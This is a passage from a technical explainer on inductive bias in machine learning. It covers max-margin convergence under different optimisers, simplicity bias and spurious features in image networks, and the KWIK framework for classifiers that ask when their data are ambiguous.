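where $\lVert w \rVert$ is the ordinary length of the weight vector. Dividing by the length matters because doubling all the weights doubles every score without changing any label. The theorem is that gradient descent on the logistic loss, with small enough steps and from any starting weights, converges in direction to the classifier with the largest margin. Nobody has to ask for a large margin, since it appears nowhere in the loss.

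This happens because the logistic loss falls off exponentially. Once the classifier fits every point, a training point with a score of 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much to the gradient as one of the same size with a score of 20. As the weights grow, almost all of the gradient comes from the points nearest the boundary, and the weights settle into the direction that keeps the boundary as far from those points as possible.

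After $t$ steps the weights are $\hat{w}\log t$ plus a remainder that grows far more slowly, if at all. Here $\hat{w}$ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training point a score of at least 1 on the correct side. In the two-point example $\hat{w}$ is (0.2, 0.4), which points in the direction (1, 2), as expected.

The logarithm makes this very slow. The loss shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, but for almost every dataset the error in direction shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log t$. To halve the error in direction, the designer has to square the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

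The starting weights don't affect the direction the classifier eventually reaches, but they can determine its labels throughout any practical training run, as the two-point example shows. Suppose the weights start at (2, −1) instead of zero, and the step size is 0.1. The classifier fits both training points after one step. According to the theorem, it will end up pointing along (1, 2) and labelling (1, −0.8) "no". But it labels that input "yes" for roughly the first 14 billion steps, by which time the training loss is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

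Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, proved that the logarithmic rate is the best possible with a constant step size. With an aggressive schedule of step sizes, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. So the step size, which designers mostly choose for speed and stability, also affects which classifier they have when they stop.

Soudry and colleagues looked for the same slow drift in a real network, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the loss on held-out images more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, but the network's error rate on them fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent. The loss rose because the growing weights increased the penalty for the remaining mistakes. A designer who stopped when the held-out loss began to rise would have kept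 a worse classifier. Most of the improvement, though, came before the network fitted its training data. By epoch 400 it got 0.07 per cent of the training images wrong, and the next 3,600 epochs reduced the held-out error by 0.2 percentage points.

### A different margin for each optimiser

The margin depends on how one measures the size of the weights. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, considered steepest descent, a family of optimisers that look for the step with the best trade-off between reducing the loss and staying small. Gradient descent measures a step by its ordinary length. Sign descent measures it by the largest change to any one weight, and coordinate descent by the sum of the changes. For exponential losses, they proved that each method approaches the largest margin by its own measure. The two-point example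 bears this out:

| Optimiser | Direction of the weights | Margin by ordinary length | Margin by largest weight | Margin by sum of weights | Label for (1, −0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | **2.24** | 2.5 | 1.67 | no |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 2.12 | **3** | 1.5 | yes |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | **2** | no |

Each optimiser has the best figure in one column, so "choose the classifier with the largest margin" is not neutral advice.

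One more label can remove the disagreement. If the designer marks (1, −0.8) "yes" and adds it to the training data, the weights (1, 0) have the largest margin by all three measures, whether in quarts or in gallons. Here the designer could predict the outcome and change it, provided they knew which input to label.

The theorem also depends on the loss. Gunasekar and colleagues explain that with the squared loss, which penalises the squared difference between the score and a target of +1 or −1, gradient descent ends at the perfectly fitting weights closest to where it started. From (2, −1) it ends at (2.2, −0.6), which labels (1, −0.8) "yes" however long training continues. They also showed that with AdaGrad, an optimiser that scales each weight's steps by the history of its slopes, the final direction can depend on the starting weights and the step size even with an exponential loss.

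Developers mostly train large language models with other optimisers. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) reports that, among the 28 highest-scoring models on one index, every optimiser the developers have disclosed is a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon.

Adam divides a running average of each weight's slope by a running estimate of that slope's typical size. In the two-point example the second slope is always twice the first, so the division cancels the difference and Adam moves along (1, 1), like sign descent. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved more generally that Adam approaches the largest margin when the size of the weight vector is measured by its largest weight, and does so much faster than gradient descent approaches its own maximum margin.

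Their proof leaves out a tiny constant, by default 0.00000001, that Adam software normally adds to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Late in training the slopes become smaller than this constant, the division stops equalising them, and Adam starts to behave like gradient descent. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, worked out how long the change takes. Adam's steps come to resemble those of gradient descent fairly early, but the classifier keeps its old direction for far longer, because its weights are already large and each new step is small. In their experiments with the smallest constant, the steps had become almost entirely like those of gradient descent while 83 per cent of the gap between the two kinds of margin remained. In the two-point example, Adam would therefore label (1, −0.8) "yes" for a long time and eventually switch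 to "no", while classifying both training points correctly throughout.

The number of examples in each step also matters. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, used Adam to train a linear classifier on four points with four features each. It approached the same kind of margin as sign descent when every step used all four points, but the margin of gradient descent when every step used a single point. Developers often choose the number of examples per step to fit their hardware's memory.

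Muon works on whole matrices of weights. A matrix can stretch its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and Muon alters each update so that the stretch is the same in every direction. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis proved in *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) that an idealised Muon maximises a margin too, with the size of a matrix measured by its greatest stretch. This need not hold for every version of Muon, and *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) is about how Muon can lose that bias.

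### What changes in a large network

Several of the theorem's conditions fail for a language model. No model can fit ordinary text perfectly, because the same words can have different continuations, so the data are not separable. Training also stops long before reaching a limit that takes billions of steps. A separable dataset has a single classifier with the largest ordinary margin, but Soudry and colleagues point out that a non-linear network has many equivalent ones. Their theorem does apply if the designer trains only one layer of the network and the network's units stop switching on and off, but people seldom train networks that way.

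So experiments are needed to find out whether the optimiser changes what large networks learn. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that it does, and that designers should choose optimisers for the kind of solution they produce as well as for speed. In one test they trained networks on three versions of a handwritten-digit task in succession, from identical starting weights. Networks trained with Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how weights affect one another, forgot less of the earlier versions than networks trained with AdamW or plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on a few examples at a time. The differences are clear, but the networks are tiny, and Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a contribution to method.

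They also raise the objection that redesigning the model might achieve whatever a new optimiser can. For example, converting to gallons has exactly the same effect on gradient descent as leaving the data in quarts and making the second weight's steps sixteen times smaller. They accept the point, but reply that the optimiser may still be easier to change, especially in fine-tuning, where the architecture is already fixed.

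Two experiments with spurious features are closer to the two-point example. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) describes a small network that had to tell the digit 0 from the digits 1 and 2, with a red patch in the corner of every 0 and a green patch on the others. The network relied more on the shapes of the digits when trained with Adam than with SGD, and scored 86 per cent on the test rather than 66.6 per cent. Its answers matched a linear classifier's 95.5 per cent of the time when trained with SGD and 84 per cent when trained with Adam.

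In a similar experiment in *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), the better optimiser depended on the brightness of a spurious pixel, so Adam is not always the safer choice. With a faint pixel, SGD did better than Muon or Adam, because the digit was the more prominent feature and SGD concentrated on it. With a bright pixel, SGD concentrated on the pixel, and Muon, which learned both features at once, did better. Brightness is a matter of scale, like quarts and gallons, so the effect of scale in the linear result seems to hold in small networks too. The designer needs to know how prominent the spurious feature is to tell which optimiser will help, and a designer who knew that could probably remove the feature.

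The evidence from language models is thinner and points to smaller effects. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares models trained with different optimisers from the same starting weights on the same stream of text. After 10,000 steps, the difference in loss between a Muon model and an Adam model stayed close to 0.07 across batches of held-out text. If the two models had become good at different things, the difference should have varied more. On this evidence, the choice of optimiser mainly affects how much a model has learned by a given step, at least when each optimiser uses its best learning rate.

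*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, warns that models with similar held-out losses may still behave differently on later tasks. It adds that noisy benchmarks and differences in prompts can create apparent gaps. The constant 0.07 doesn't rule out different behaviour on later tasks, because the held-out text came from the same source as the training text.

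## Images with two features that both predict the label

Nobody can calculate by hand which rule a large image network will learn, but an experimenter can build training data that two known rules fit equally well and then check which one the network follows. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, did this with pictures made of two halves, a handwritten digit and a small colour photograph. Every picture in one class joins a 0 to a car, and every picture in the other joins a 1 to a truck. Classifying by the digit and classifying by the photograph give the same answer for all of these pictures. They would give different answers for a 0 joined to a truck, but the training data contain no such picture.

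The digits are much easier to classify than the photographs. A linear classifier gets 99.9 per cent of the labels right from the digits alone, but only 68.9 per cent from the photographs alone. Deep networks do far better on the photographs. GoogLeNet, an image network, reached 95.4 per cent using only the photographs.

Shah and colleagues trained four image networks on 50,000 of the joined pictures. To find out which half each network relied on, they replaced one half of each test picture with the corresponding half of another picture chosen at random, and kept the original label. They scored the results by AUC, which measures how well a network ranks one class above the other. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

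| Network | Digits replaced at random | Photographs replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| ResNet50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

So all four networks had learned to go only by the digit. The result was the same with other digits, and with aeroplanes and ships in place of cars and trucks. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) repeated the experiment and found the same pattern. An ordinary network scored 48 per cent with the digits randomised and 99.9 per cent with the photographs randomised, and so did a network trained with an extra penalty based on a measure of simplicity.

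The scores the networks used to choose labels also stayed essentially the same when Shah and colleagues scrambled the photographs, so a 0 joined to a truck gets about as confident an answer as a 0 joined to a car. A designer who relied on low-confidence answers to detect unusual pictures would miss these.

The digit isn't a spurious feature in this experiment, because nobody had an intended concept for these pictures. Shah and colleagues conjecture that spurious features in real data tend to be the simple ones. For example, colour separates white swans from bears until the data include a polar bear. The conjecture is plausible, but it can't be tested with these pictures.

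### What made no difference

For most of their further tests, Shah and colleagues used artificial data, where simplicity can be defined exactly. Each input is a list of numbers, each of which is a feature. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify the data as well as possible using that feature alone. A linear feature, which is positive for one class and negative for the other, needs one piece, while a "slab" feature with five bands that alternate between the two classes needs four.

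When one linear feature and many slab features all predicted the label perfectly, the networks used only the linear one. A network with 2,000 hidden units did so even with 249 slab features. The result was the same for three optimisers, including Adam, combined with four activation functions (what each unit applies to its input, such as the ReLU). It also held with penalties on large weights, dropout (switching units off at random during training), and starting weights ten times larger or smaller. The networks could learn the slab features, and did so when Shah and colleagues removed the linear one.

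This is odd given the maximum-margin theorem for linear classifiers, because a network that used every feature would have a much larger margin than one that used a single feature. Shah and colleagues proved that gradient descent need not find the larger-margin network, at least early in training. In a simplified version of the data, after a fixed number of steps, the weights of a network with one hidden layer are larger on the linear feature than on a three-band slab by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of features. The slab weights have hardly moved from their starting values. Their proof covers only early training, so it doesn't contradict results about where training would end up after billions of steps.

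In another test, networks relied on the simple feature even though it was less accurate than the alternatives. The linear feature could predict at most 95 per cent of the labels correctly, while each of 49 seven-band slab features could predict all of them. Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of training settings on each of six networks and kept the one with the best validation accuracy for each network. Every selected network relied on the linear feature alone and scored 94 or 95 per cent on the test. The networks had fitted most of the remaining training examples by memorising them. A designer could not have told from the 95 per cent score that the same network could reach 100 per cent if the linear feature were removed.

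Ensembles, which average the answers of several separately trained networks, helped only when the features were equally simple. When the data had only five-band slabs and too few training examples, single networks scored about 75 per cent. Different starting weights led the networks to use different slabs, so an ensemble of ten raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Shah and colleagues then combined slabs that predicted the label perfectly with a linear feature that predicted it 75 per cent of the time. Every network relied on the linear feature and made the same mistakes, so an ensemble of ten still scored 75 per cent. A method that looks for doubtful cases by checking whether several models disagree would miss these mistakes.

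Adversarial training did somewhat better. It trains a classifier on inputs altered slightly to raise the loss as much as possible, which ought to reward the classifier for relying on many features. With ten five-band slabs and ten seven-band slabs, a classifier that used all twenty could have withstood alterations of size 0.62, and one that used only the five-band slabs could have withstood 0.30. The trained networks withstood 0.25, and training failed when Shah and colleagues required them to withstand 0.30 or more. The networks had combined the simpler five-band slabs but still ignored the seven-band ones. Shah and colleagues conclude that neither ensembles nor adversarial training removes the bias on their datasets.

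### Making a network use the photographs

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, did get a network to use the photographs, though not by ordinary training. He used a small network with four fully connected layers and a harsher test, which replaced one half of each image with the same half of an image from the opposite class, rather than with a random one. A network that relies only on the digit then gets every label wrong when the digits are swapped and none wrong when the photographs are.

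After normal training, swapping the digits produced nearly 100 per cent error, while swapping the photographs had no effect. The two strongest patterns in the network's first layer were digit detectors, with little in the part that receives the photograph.

Yunis then made the network start again without those patterns. Any matrix of weights can be broken down into a ranked list of input directions, where the top ones are those the matrix amplifies most. After each round of training he stored the top three directions from every layer, reset the network to new weights, and trained it on the same pictures while removing the stored directions from every step. If the columns of $V$ are the stored directions, the gradient for a weight matrix $W$ becomes

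$$\nabla W\,(I - VV^{\top}),$$

and he treated the weights themselves in the same way. Over successive rounds the network first turned to finer and finer details of the digits. Once it had lost most of those too, it began to use the photographs. In late rounds, swapping the photographs caused more than 70 per cent error, and swapping the digits caused less than 50 per cent.

The two sets of results are compatible. Shah and colleagues claim that a network trained in the standard way, or with the usual variations, does not use the photographs, and Yunis's first round confirms this for a different network. He adds that the same pictures and labels can teach a network to use the photographs if something prevents it from relying on the easier feature. He also found that switching to the Muon optimiser did not have this effect. His summary of the earlier work is a little too strong. He says that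 scale, regularisation and ensembles all failed on the joined pictures, but Shah and colleagues tested width, dropout and ensembles on slab data.

Yunis also tested how well a linear classifier could tell cars from trucks using the networks' middle layers. It was right 65 per cent of the time with five early networks and 69 per cent with five late ones. A linear classifier working directly from the photographs gets about 69 per cent, so the early figure shows only that the middle layers had kept some of the information in the photographs, not that the early networks had learned to use it. Yunis warns that the absolute numbers are probably too high.

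The method is attractive because the designer does not have to know which feature is spurious. However, validation error rose over the rounds as the network moved to features that were harder for it to learn. The method also did not carry over to larger image networks. On a new set of photographs, ensembles built this way scored 30.4 per cent, against 29.8 per cent for ensembles of ordinary reruns. Yunis suspects that the larger networks relearned the same features in a rearranged form.

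### The cost of a rule in bits

These experiments kept the amount of data fixed. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) ask what happens as the amount grows. They treat learning as sending a message. Suppose two people have the same inputs, but only one has the labels and wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. She can send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by the information still needed to recover them exactly. A short rule that is often wrong saves bits at the start but needs extra bits for every label afterwards.

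An ideal learner, on this account, picks the rule $p$ that minimises

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p).$$

Here $L(p)$ is the rule's description length, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the rule's average excess cost, in bits per label, compared with the best possible predictions. The first term is a one-off payment and the second grows with the data. If rule 2 is longer than rule 1 but predicts better, the learner switches from rule 1 to rule 2 at

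$$N^* = \frac{L(p_2) - L(p_1)}{D(p_1) - D(p_2)}.$$

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A spurious rule takes 100 bits and wastes 0.2 bits per example. The intended rule takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.02 bits per example. A third rule, which uses every cue in the training data, reliable or not, takes 5,000 bits and wastes none.

| Training examples | Spurious rule | Intended rule | Rule that exploits every cue |
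|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **300** | 1,020 | 5,000 |
| 5,000 | **1,100** | **1,100** | 5,000 |
| 50,000 | 10,100 | **2,000** | 5,000 |
| 200,000 | 40,100 | **5,000** | **5,000** |
| 1,000,000 | 200,100 | 21,000 | **5,000** |

The learner uses the spurious rule up to 5,000 examples, the intended rule from 5,000 to 200,000, and the third rule after that. More data from the same source helps the designer at first, but later does harm if some of the cues stop working where the system will run. A held-out test on data from that source will not show that the second switch is a problem, because the third rule is the best predictor on that data.

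The designer can change where these switches happen. If new training data make the spurious rule waste 0.4 bits per example instead of 0.2, the first switch comes at about 2,400 examples. If the intended rule is more complicated, the learner adopts it later and drops it sooner. At 2,000 bits, the learner would choose it only between about 10,600 and 150,000 examples, and above 4,510 bits it would never choose it. Marty and colleagues suggest that earlier training on varied data helps because it shortens the description of the intended rule before fine-tuning begins. If it shortened that description to 300 bits and left the other rules unchanged, the first switch would come at about 1,100 examples. But earlier training could shorten the descriptions of the other rules too.

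The account also explains why more pictures of the same kind would not lead the learner in the digit experiment to rely on the photographs. The digits predict the label perfectly, so the photographs have no advantage that could add up over more examples, and the data leave the prior odds unchanged.

The test with the less accurate linear feature is harder to explain. That feature gives no information about the label for 10 per cent of the examples, so relying on it takes an extra 0.1 bits per example, or 4,000 bits over the 40,000 training examples. An ideal learner should have switched to a slab rule unless that rule took at least 4,000 more bits to describe. It may have, since seven bands hidden among fifty mixed-up numbers are hard to find. But without a measurement of that difference in description length, the result could equally mean that real networks keep using simple features for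 longer than an ideal learner would.

### Coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested the prediction on handwritten digits with two added features. The task was to say whether a digit was at least 5. Each digit was red or green, and in some versions the last column of pixels held a black-and-white pattern called the watermark. The images came from two environments. In one, small digits were green and large ones red, and in the other the colours were reversed.

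In the first scenario, three quarters of the pictures come from one environment and there is no informative watermark. Colour alone gives the right label 75 per cent of the time, while the shape of the digit always does. By the standard entropy formula, a learner that uses colour needs about 0.81 extra bits per example to specify the label. Colour is easy to learn, so the theory predicts that networks will use colour when they have few examples and shape when they have more.

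In the second scenario the environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless. Marty and colleagues also reversed 15 per cent of the labels before choosing the colours, so a network that read every digit correctly would match only 85 per cent of the labels. Each image's watermark came from a bank of fifty patterns specific to its environment. A network that memorised all hundred patterns could identify the environment, combine it with the colour, and get every label right, including the reversed ones. The theory predicts that the network will rely on shape at first and the watermark later. Simplicity bias favours the intended rule here because the unreliable cue is the more complicated one.

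To predict when a network would switch rules, the researchers needed each rule's length in bits, which can't be read directly from a trained network. They estimated it by prequential coding. They trained a network on a few examples, recorded its losses on the next batch, retrained it on all the examples so far, and repeated this with further batches. The estimated length is the total loss in excess of the level at which the network finally settles. To isolate the rule for one feature, they shuffled all the others. They then trained fresh networks on the original pictures at many dataset sizes and measured how far accuracy fell when they shuffled one feature across the test set.

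The networks changed features in the predicted order and at about the predicted sizes, with a correlation of 0.976 between predicted and observed switching points across all the versions Marty and colleagues tried. A less reliable colour made the first switch happen earlier, and a larger bank of watermarks delayed the second. The main difference was that the ideal learner switches rules all at once, while the networks switched gradually and used a mixture of features around the switching point.

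This is good evidence, but under prequential coding a rule is simple if this kind of network can learn it from few examples, so it would be almost circular to conclude that networks learn simple rules first. The prediction still has some value because Marty and colleagues measured each feature separately and then correctly predicted what would happen when the features competed.

They used small networks with two hidden layers, partly because each estimate requires so many training runs. They also had to know the features in advance to shuffle them. This makes it hard to apply the suggestion from the second scenario, that limiting the amount of training data can keep a network on the intended rule, because stopping at the right number of examples requires knowing where both switches are.

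### Where the preference for simple rules comes from

Researchers use "simplicity bias" for several related tendencies. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) distinguishes between a bias towards simple functions, over-reliance on the simplest predictive feature, and the tendency to learn slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones. It adds a fourth tendency, in which networks trained to estimate how probable an image is give higher probabilities to simple images. Measures of simplicity also differ and can conflict. The rule for adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 13 is very simple by description length, since it takes one line to write. It is still complicated by any measure of smoothness, because its answer falls from 12 to 0 whenever the sum reaches a multiple of 13.

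Part of the preference is there before training starts. The eight inputs with features A, B and C give a small case that can be worked out exactly. Take a linear classifier with one weight per feature, draw the three weights independently from a bell curve centred on zero, and count a score of zero as "no". Only 32 of the 256 possible classifiers can come up, and they are far from equally likely:

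- "No to everything" has a probability of 1 in 8, since it only requires three negative weights.
- "Yes if A or B is present" has a probability of 1 in 24.
- "Go by A" has a probability of about 1 in 37.
- "Go by A, except that 101 is a no" never comes up.

If all classifiers were equally likely, each would have a probability of 1 in 256. The favoured rules are mostly simple, but the learner never produces "yes only if A and B are both present", which is also simple. The learner is biased towards rules that a weighted sum can easily express, which overlap with the rules people call simple.

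Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis reported a similar pattern in 2018 for networks with hidden layers, where random weights produced simple functions far more often than complex ones. In 2025 Mingard and colleagues predicted quite well which functions trained networks would learn on small yes/no problems by combining how often untrained networks produce each function with how well that function fits the data. Similarly, the untrained language models that Goldblum and colleagues sampled tended to produce repetitive sequences.

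The activation function affects which functions are common among networks with random weights. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measures a network's complexity by moving in a straight line from one training input to another and adding up all the rises and falls in the output. Teney and colleagues compared trained networks with different activation functions, then disturbed the weights at random and measured again. The most accurate network for a dataset about electricity had irregular activation functions, and its disturbed versions were far more complex than those of a ReLU network. Complex functions took up more of its space of possible weights, so training was more likely to find one. They conclude that the simplicity bias comes from the choice of architecture and is not an inevitable effect of gradient descent.

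Training does contribute, however, partly because the logistic loss flattens out for examples with high scores. Once the digits have pushed the scores from 0 to 10, the photographs pull on the weights about 1/11,000 as strongly as they did at the start. Yunis gives a similar account, in which training does little to teach the network more about examples it already gets right.

Another of Shah and colleagues' slab experiments gives the clearest evidence that training contributes to the bias. They took a network that already classified perfectly using the slabs and continued training it on data that also had a linear feature. The network kept using the slabs, which still gave every label correctly, but it began to use the linear feature too. If only the initial weights mattered, it should have used the slabs alone. When they started from a mix of slab-trained and random weights that was at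 least half random, the finished network used only the linear feature. Earlier training on the harder feature therefore reduced the bias towards the linear one without removing it.

Both sides seem to be right about different things. The architecture largely determines which features are easy for a network to learn, and gradient descent then favours those features at the expense of the others. The evidence from untrained networks is strongest on problems small enough that researchers can count the functions. It is weaker for a large network that has two nearly perfect features available and learns one of them first.

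### When a simpler rule is a worse rule

Teney and colleagues also asked whether designers should want the bias. They ran an automated search for new activation functions that adjusted about fifty points on a curve, trained a new network with each version, and kept the changes that improved accuracy on validation data. If the search finds nothing better than the ReLU, the usual bias probably suits the task.

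The search found almost no improvement for classifying small images. Starting from a ReLU, it arrived at a slightly smoothed version that closely resembles one developers already use. Teney and colleagues think this is because researchers refined their networks on such images for years. But they measured success on held-out images from the same collections, which cannot show whether the networks rely on the features people would want them to use.

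The usual bias did worse on other tasks. When Teney and colleagues trained networks to predict a digit's value as a number on a scale instead of choosing among ten classes, the new activation functions clearly beat the ReLU on the same images. On most of sixteen tables of real data, ordinary networks did worse than decision trees, which split the data at sharp thresholds, and the new functions closed the gap. A small change in a table, such as from Friday to Saturday, can greatly change the right answer, and a network biased towards smooth functions will be slow to learn this. The best level of complexity varied between tables.

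The gains were largest on arithmetic with remainders. A network with a learned activation function mastered one addition task about ten times faster than a ReLU network. A single activation function learned from 22 such tasks averaged 61.5 per cent accuracy across them, compared with 19.9 per cent for the ReLU.

They also returned to images that joined digits to photographs, this time with ten classes. The ReLU network relied on the digits, and its accuracy was no better than chance (10 per cent) when only the photographs predicted the label. With an activation function learned for the purpose, the same network relied much more on the photographs, but it was still less accurate on them than a network trained on images in which only the photograph predicted the label. If training continued for long enough, it gradually went back to relying on the digits.

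Shah and colleagues had found that activation functions made no difference, but they had tried only standard ones, on slab data. Teney and colleagues searched for a function that would favour the photographs. The search required validation pictures in which the photograph matched the label and the digit was random. A designer who had such pictures could add them directly to the training data, and the rule "go by the digit" would then no longer fit that data.

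## A classifier that asks when its data are ambiguous

A designer who notices that the digit and the photograph are separate features can settle which one matters by labelling a 0 joined to a truck, but many designers will not notice. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) suggested leaving that job to the learner. He considered a machine that learns from rated examples which outcomes people value. He feared that it might give high ratings to animatronic puppets that proclaim their happiness, because whoever assembled the examples thought it too obvious to mention that puppets don't count. Yudkowsky had predicted a similar mistake for Hibbard's smile detector. Soares concluded that a safe learner has to find the respects in which its examples do not vary and ask its operators whether those respects matter.

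In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues called this problem inductive ambiguity identification. In their version of the tank story, every Soviet tank is in sunshine and every American one is under cloud. They want a classifier that can recognise that it has seen no Soviet tank on a cloudy day and ask the user about one. Both proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a talk Taylor gave in 2016, gives the example of a classifier trained only on house cats and dogs, which may have no way to infer that wild cats are cats.

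### Answer when the hypotheses agree, otherwise ask

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) had already described a method for very small problems. It treats learning as a game, usually called KWIK, in which inputs arrive one at a time. For each input, the learner must either give a label or answer "I don't know". After an "I don't know", it is shown the correct label. One wrong label loses the game, and the learner must also keep the number of "I don't know" answers below a fixed limit.

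The simplest way to play is to keep a list of hypotheses:

1. Start with every hypothesis in some finite class.
2. When an input arrives, work out which label each remaining hypothesis gives it.
3. If they all give the same label, answer with that label.
4. If they don't, ask for the correct label and cross out every hypothesis that gave a different one.

If the true rule is in the class and the labels contain no noise, this learner never gives a wrong label. The true rule always survives step 4, so when the remaining hypotheses agree, they agree with the true rule. The learner asks only when at least two remaining hypotheses disagree, so each answer eliminates at least one of them, but never the true rule. For a class of $|H|$ hypotheses, it therefore asks at most $|H| - 1$ questions.

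Take the eight inputs with features A, B and C, and suppose the class contains only the five rules with short names. All five fit the four original labels. If the designer wants "go by A" and the other four inputs arrive in order, the game goes like this:

| New input | Rules that give "yes" | Rules that give "no" | Designer's label | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 010 | B; A or B | A; A and B; majority | no | A; A and B; majority |
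| 011 | majority | A; A and B | no | A; A and B |
| 100 | A | A and B | yes | A |
| 101 | A | none | not needed | A |

The learner asks three questions, one fewer than the limit of four, and then labels 101 correctly without asking. If 100 and 010 had come first, two questions would have been enough.

Now suppose the class contains all 256 classifiers. Those that fit the labels so far always split evenly on an unlabelled input, so the learner asks about all eight inputs and never generalises. A learner that asks questions therefore still needs an inductive bias, which comes from the choice of class. It can ask fewer questions only because somebody has already ruled out most classifiers.

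The right hypothesis class can greatly reduce the number of questions a learner needs to ask. In an example from Li and colleagues, one regular at a bar starts fights and another prevents them, and the owner wants to predict whether tonight's group will fight. Twenty regulars can form 1,048,576 different groups, but there are only 380 ways to choose the instigator and the peacemaker, so the owner needs to ask at most 379 questions.

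A learner may need the full $|H| - 1$ questions. Suppose a lock has 10,000 possible codes and the learner has to say whether each code it sees opens the lock. Each "no" rules out only one code, so the learner may ask 9,999 times. If it guessed "no" instead of asking, it would make at most one mistake. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) describes an earlier algorithm that asks fewer questions if it is allowed some mistakes, and that works for any finite class. With $k$ mistakes allowed, it needs at most $(k+1)|H|^{1/(k+1)}$ questions. For 10,000 hypotheses, that is 200 questions with one mistake and about 65 with two.

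Taylor and colleagues wanted the strict version because they were interested in systems for which one mistake could be a catastrophe. For the same reason, they had a low opinion of conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels and guarantees that the set contains the right one about 95 per cent of the time. That guarantee also requires new inputs to resemble the old ones statistically, whereas KWIK's holds for any sequence of inputs, even if the Soviets start painting their tanks to look American once they learn that the classifier is in use.

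### When the true rule is not on the list

The guarantee fails if the class does not contain the true rule. Suppose the designer wants "go by A, except that 101 is a no", and the learner has the same five rules as before. The designer's first three labels are the same as in the table, so only "go by A" is left when 101 arrives. The learner wrongly labels it "yes". With one rule left, the learner will never ask another question, so no later label can correct it.

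Noise can have the same effect. The learner rules out a hypothesis after one conflicting label, so a single mistake by the labeller can eliminate the true rule. Li and colleagues have versions for noisy labels, but they need many more questions. By their formula, estimating how often one biased coin comes up heads, to within five percentage points and with 99 per cent confidence, takes about 1,060 tosses.

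*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) points out a further obstacle, which is that storing every remaining hypothesis can take an exponential amount of memory. Some classes allow shortcuts. If the learner knows that an exact score is a weighted sum of $d$ features, it can use algebra and ask at most $d$ questions. From a score of 3 for (1, 1, 1) and 1 for (1, 0, 0), it can work out that (0, 1, 1) must score 2, whatever the weights are, but it can't determine the score for (0, 0, 1). Taylor and colleagues knew of efficient methods only for small finite classes and for linear ones with few dimensions, not for anything like a neural network. They also mention a variant by Szita and Szepesvári that handles some cases where the true rule is not among the learner's hypotheses. Even for linear rules, the number of questions this variant needs can grow exponentially with the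 number of features.

In the 2016 talk, Taylor said that the true model of the world will realistically never be on the list, because a learner's hypotheses have to fit in its head. She was trying to replace the list with a prior. The learner has a prior $Q$ over all the functions that might produce the labels, and there is an unknown "true" prior $P$. The aim is to do almost as well, on average over $P$, as a learner that knew $P$ from the start. She assumed that for some number $k$,

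$$Q(f) \ \geq\ \frac{1}{k}\,P(f) \quad \text{for every function } f.$$

If $k$ is 100 and "go by A" has a weight of one half under the true prior, the learner must give it a weight of at least 0.005. The learner's prior $Q$ can be badly wrong, but it can't rule out a function that is likely under the true prior $P$. Taylor calls this a grain of truth, because any such $Q$ is a mixture of one part $P$ and $k - 1$ parts of something else.

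The assumption limits how badly the learner can predict. The probability that $Q$ gives to a set of labels is the total weight of the functions that fit them, so it is at least $1/k$ of the probability that $P$ gives them. Measured in bits, the learner's total loss therefore exceeds that of a learner who knew $P$ by at most $\log_2 k$, however many examples there are. For $k = 1{,}000$ that is just under 10 bits. But all of this extra loss could come from a single input, if the learner gave the true label a probability of about one in a thousand when a better-informed learner would have been certain. A small total loss does not rule out a catastrophic mistake, so the learner still needs to recognise when to ask.

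Taylor reported that the work was unfinished, but early results suggested that a learner could do well and avoid catastrophic behaviour in at least some settings. The grain-of-truth assumption is easier to accept than the assumption that a short list contains the right rule. But nobody knows $P$, so nobody can check what $k$ is, and if the learner gives the true function no weight, no value of $k$ satisfies the assumption.

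### Questions about brightness

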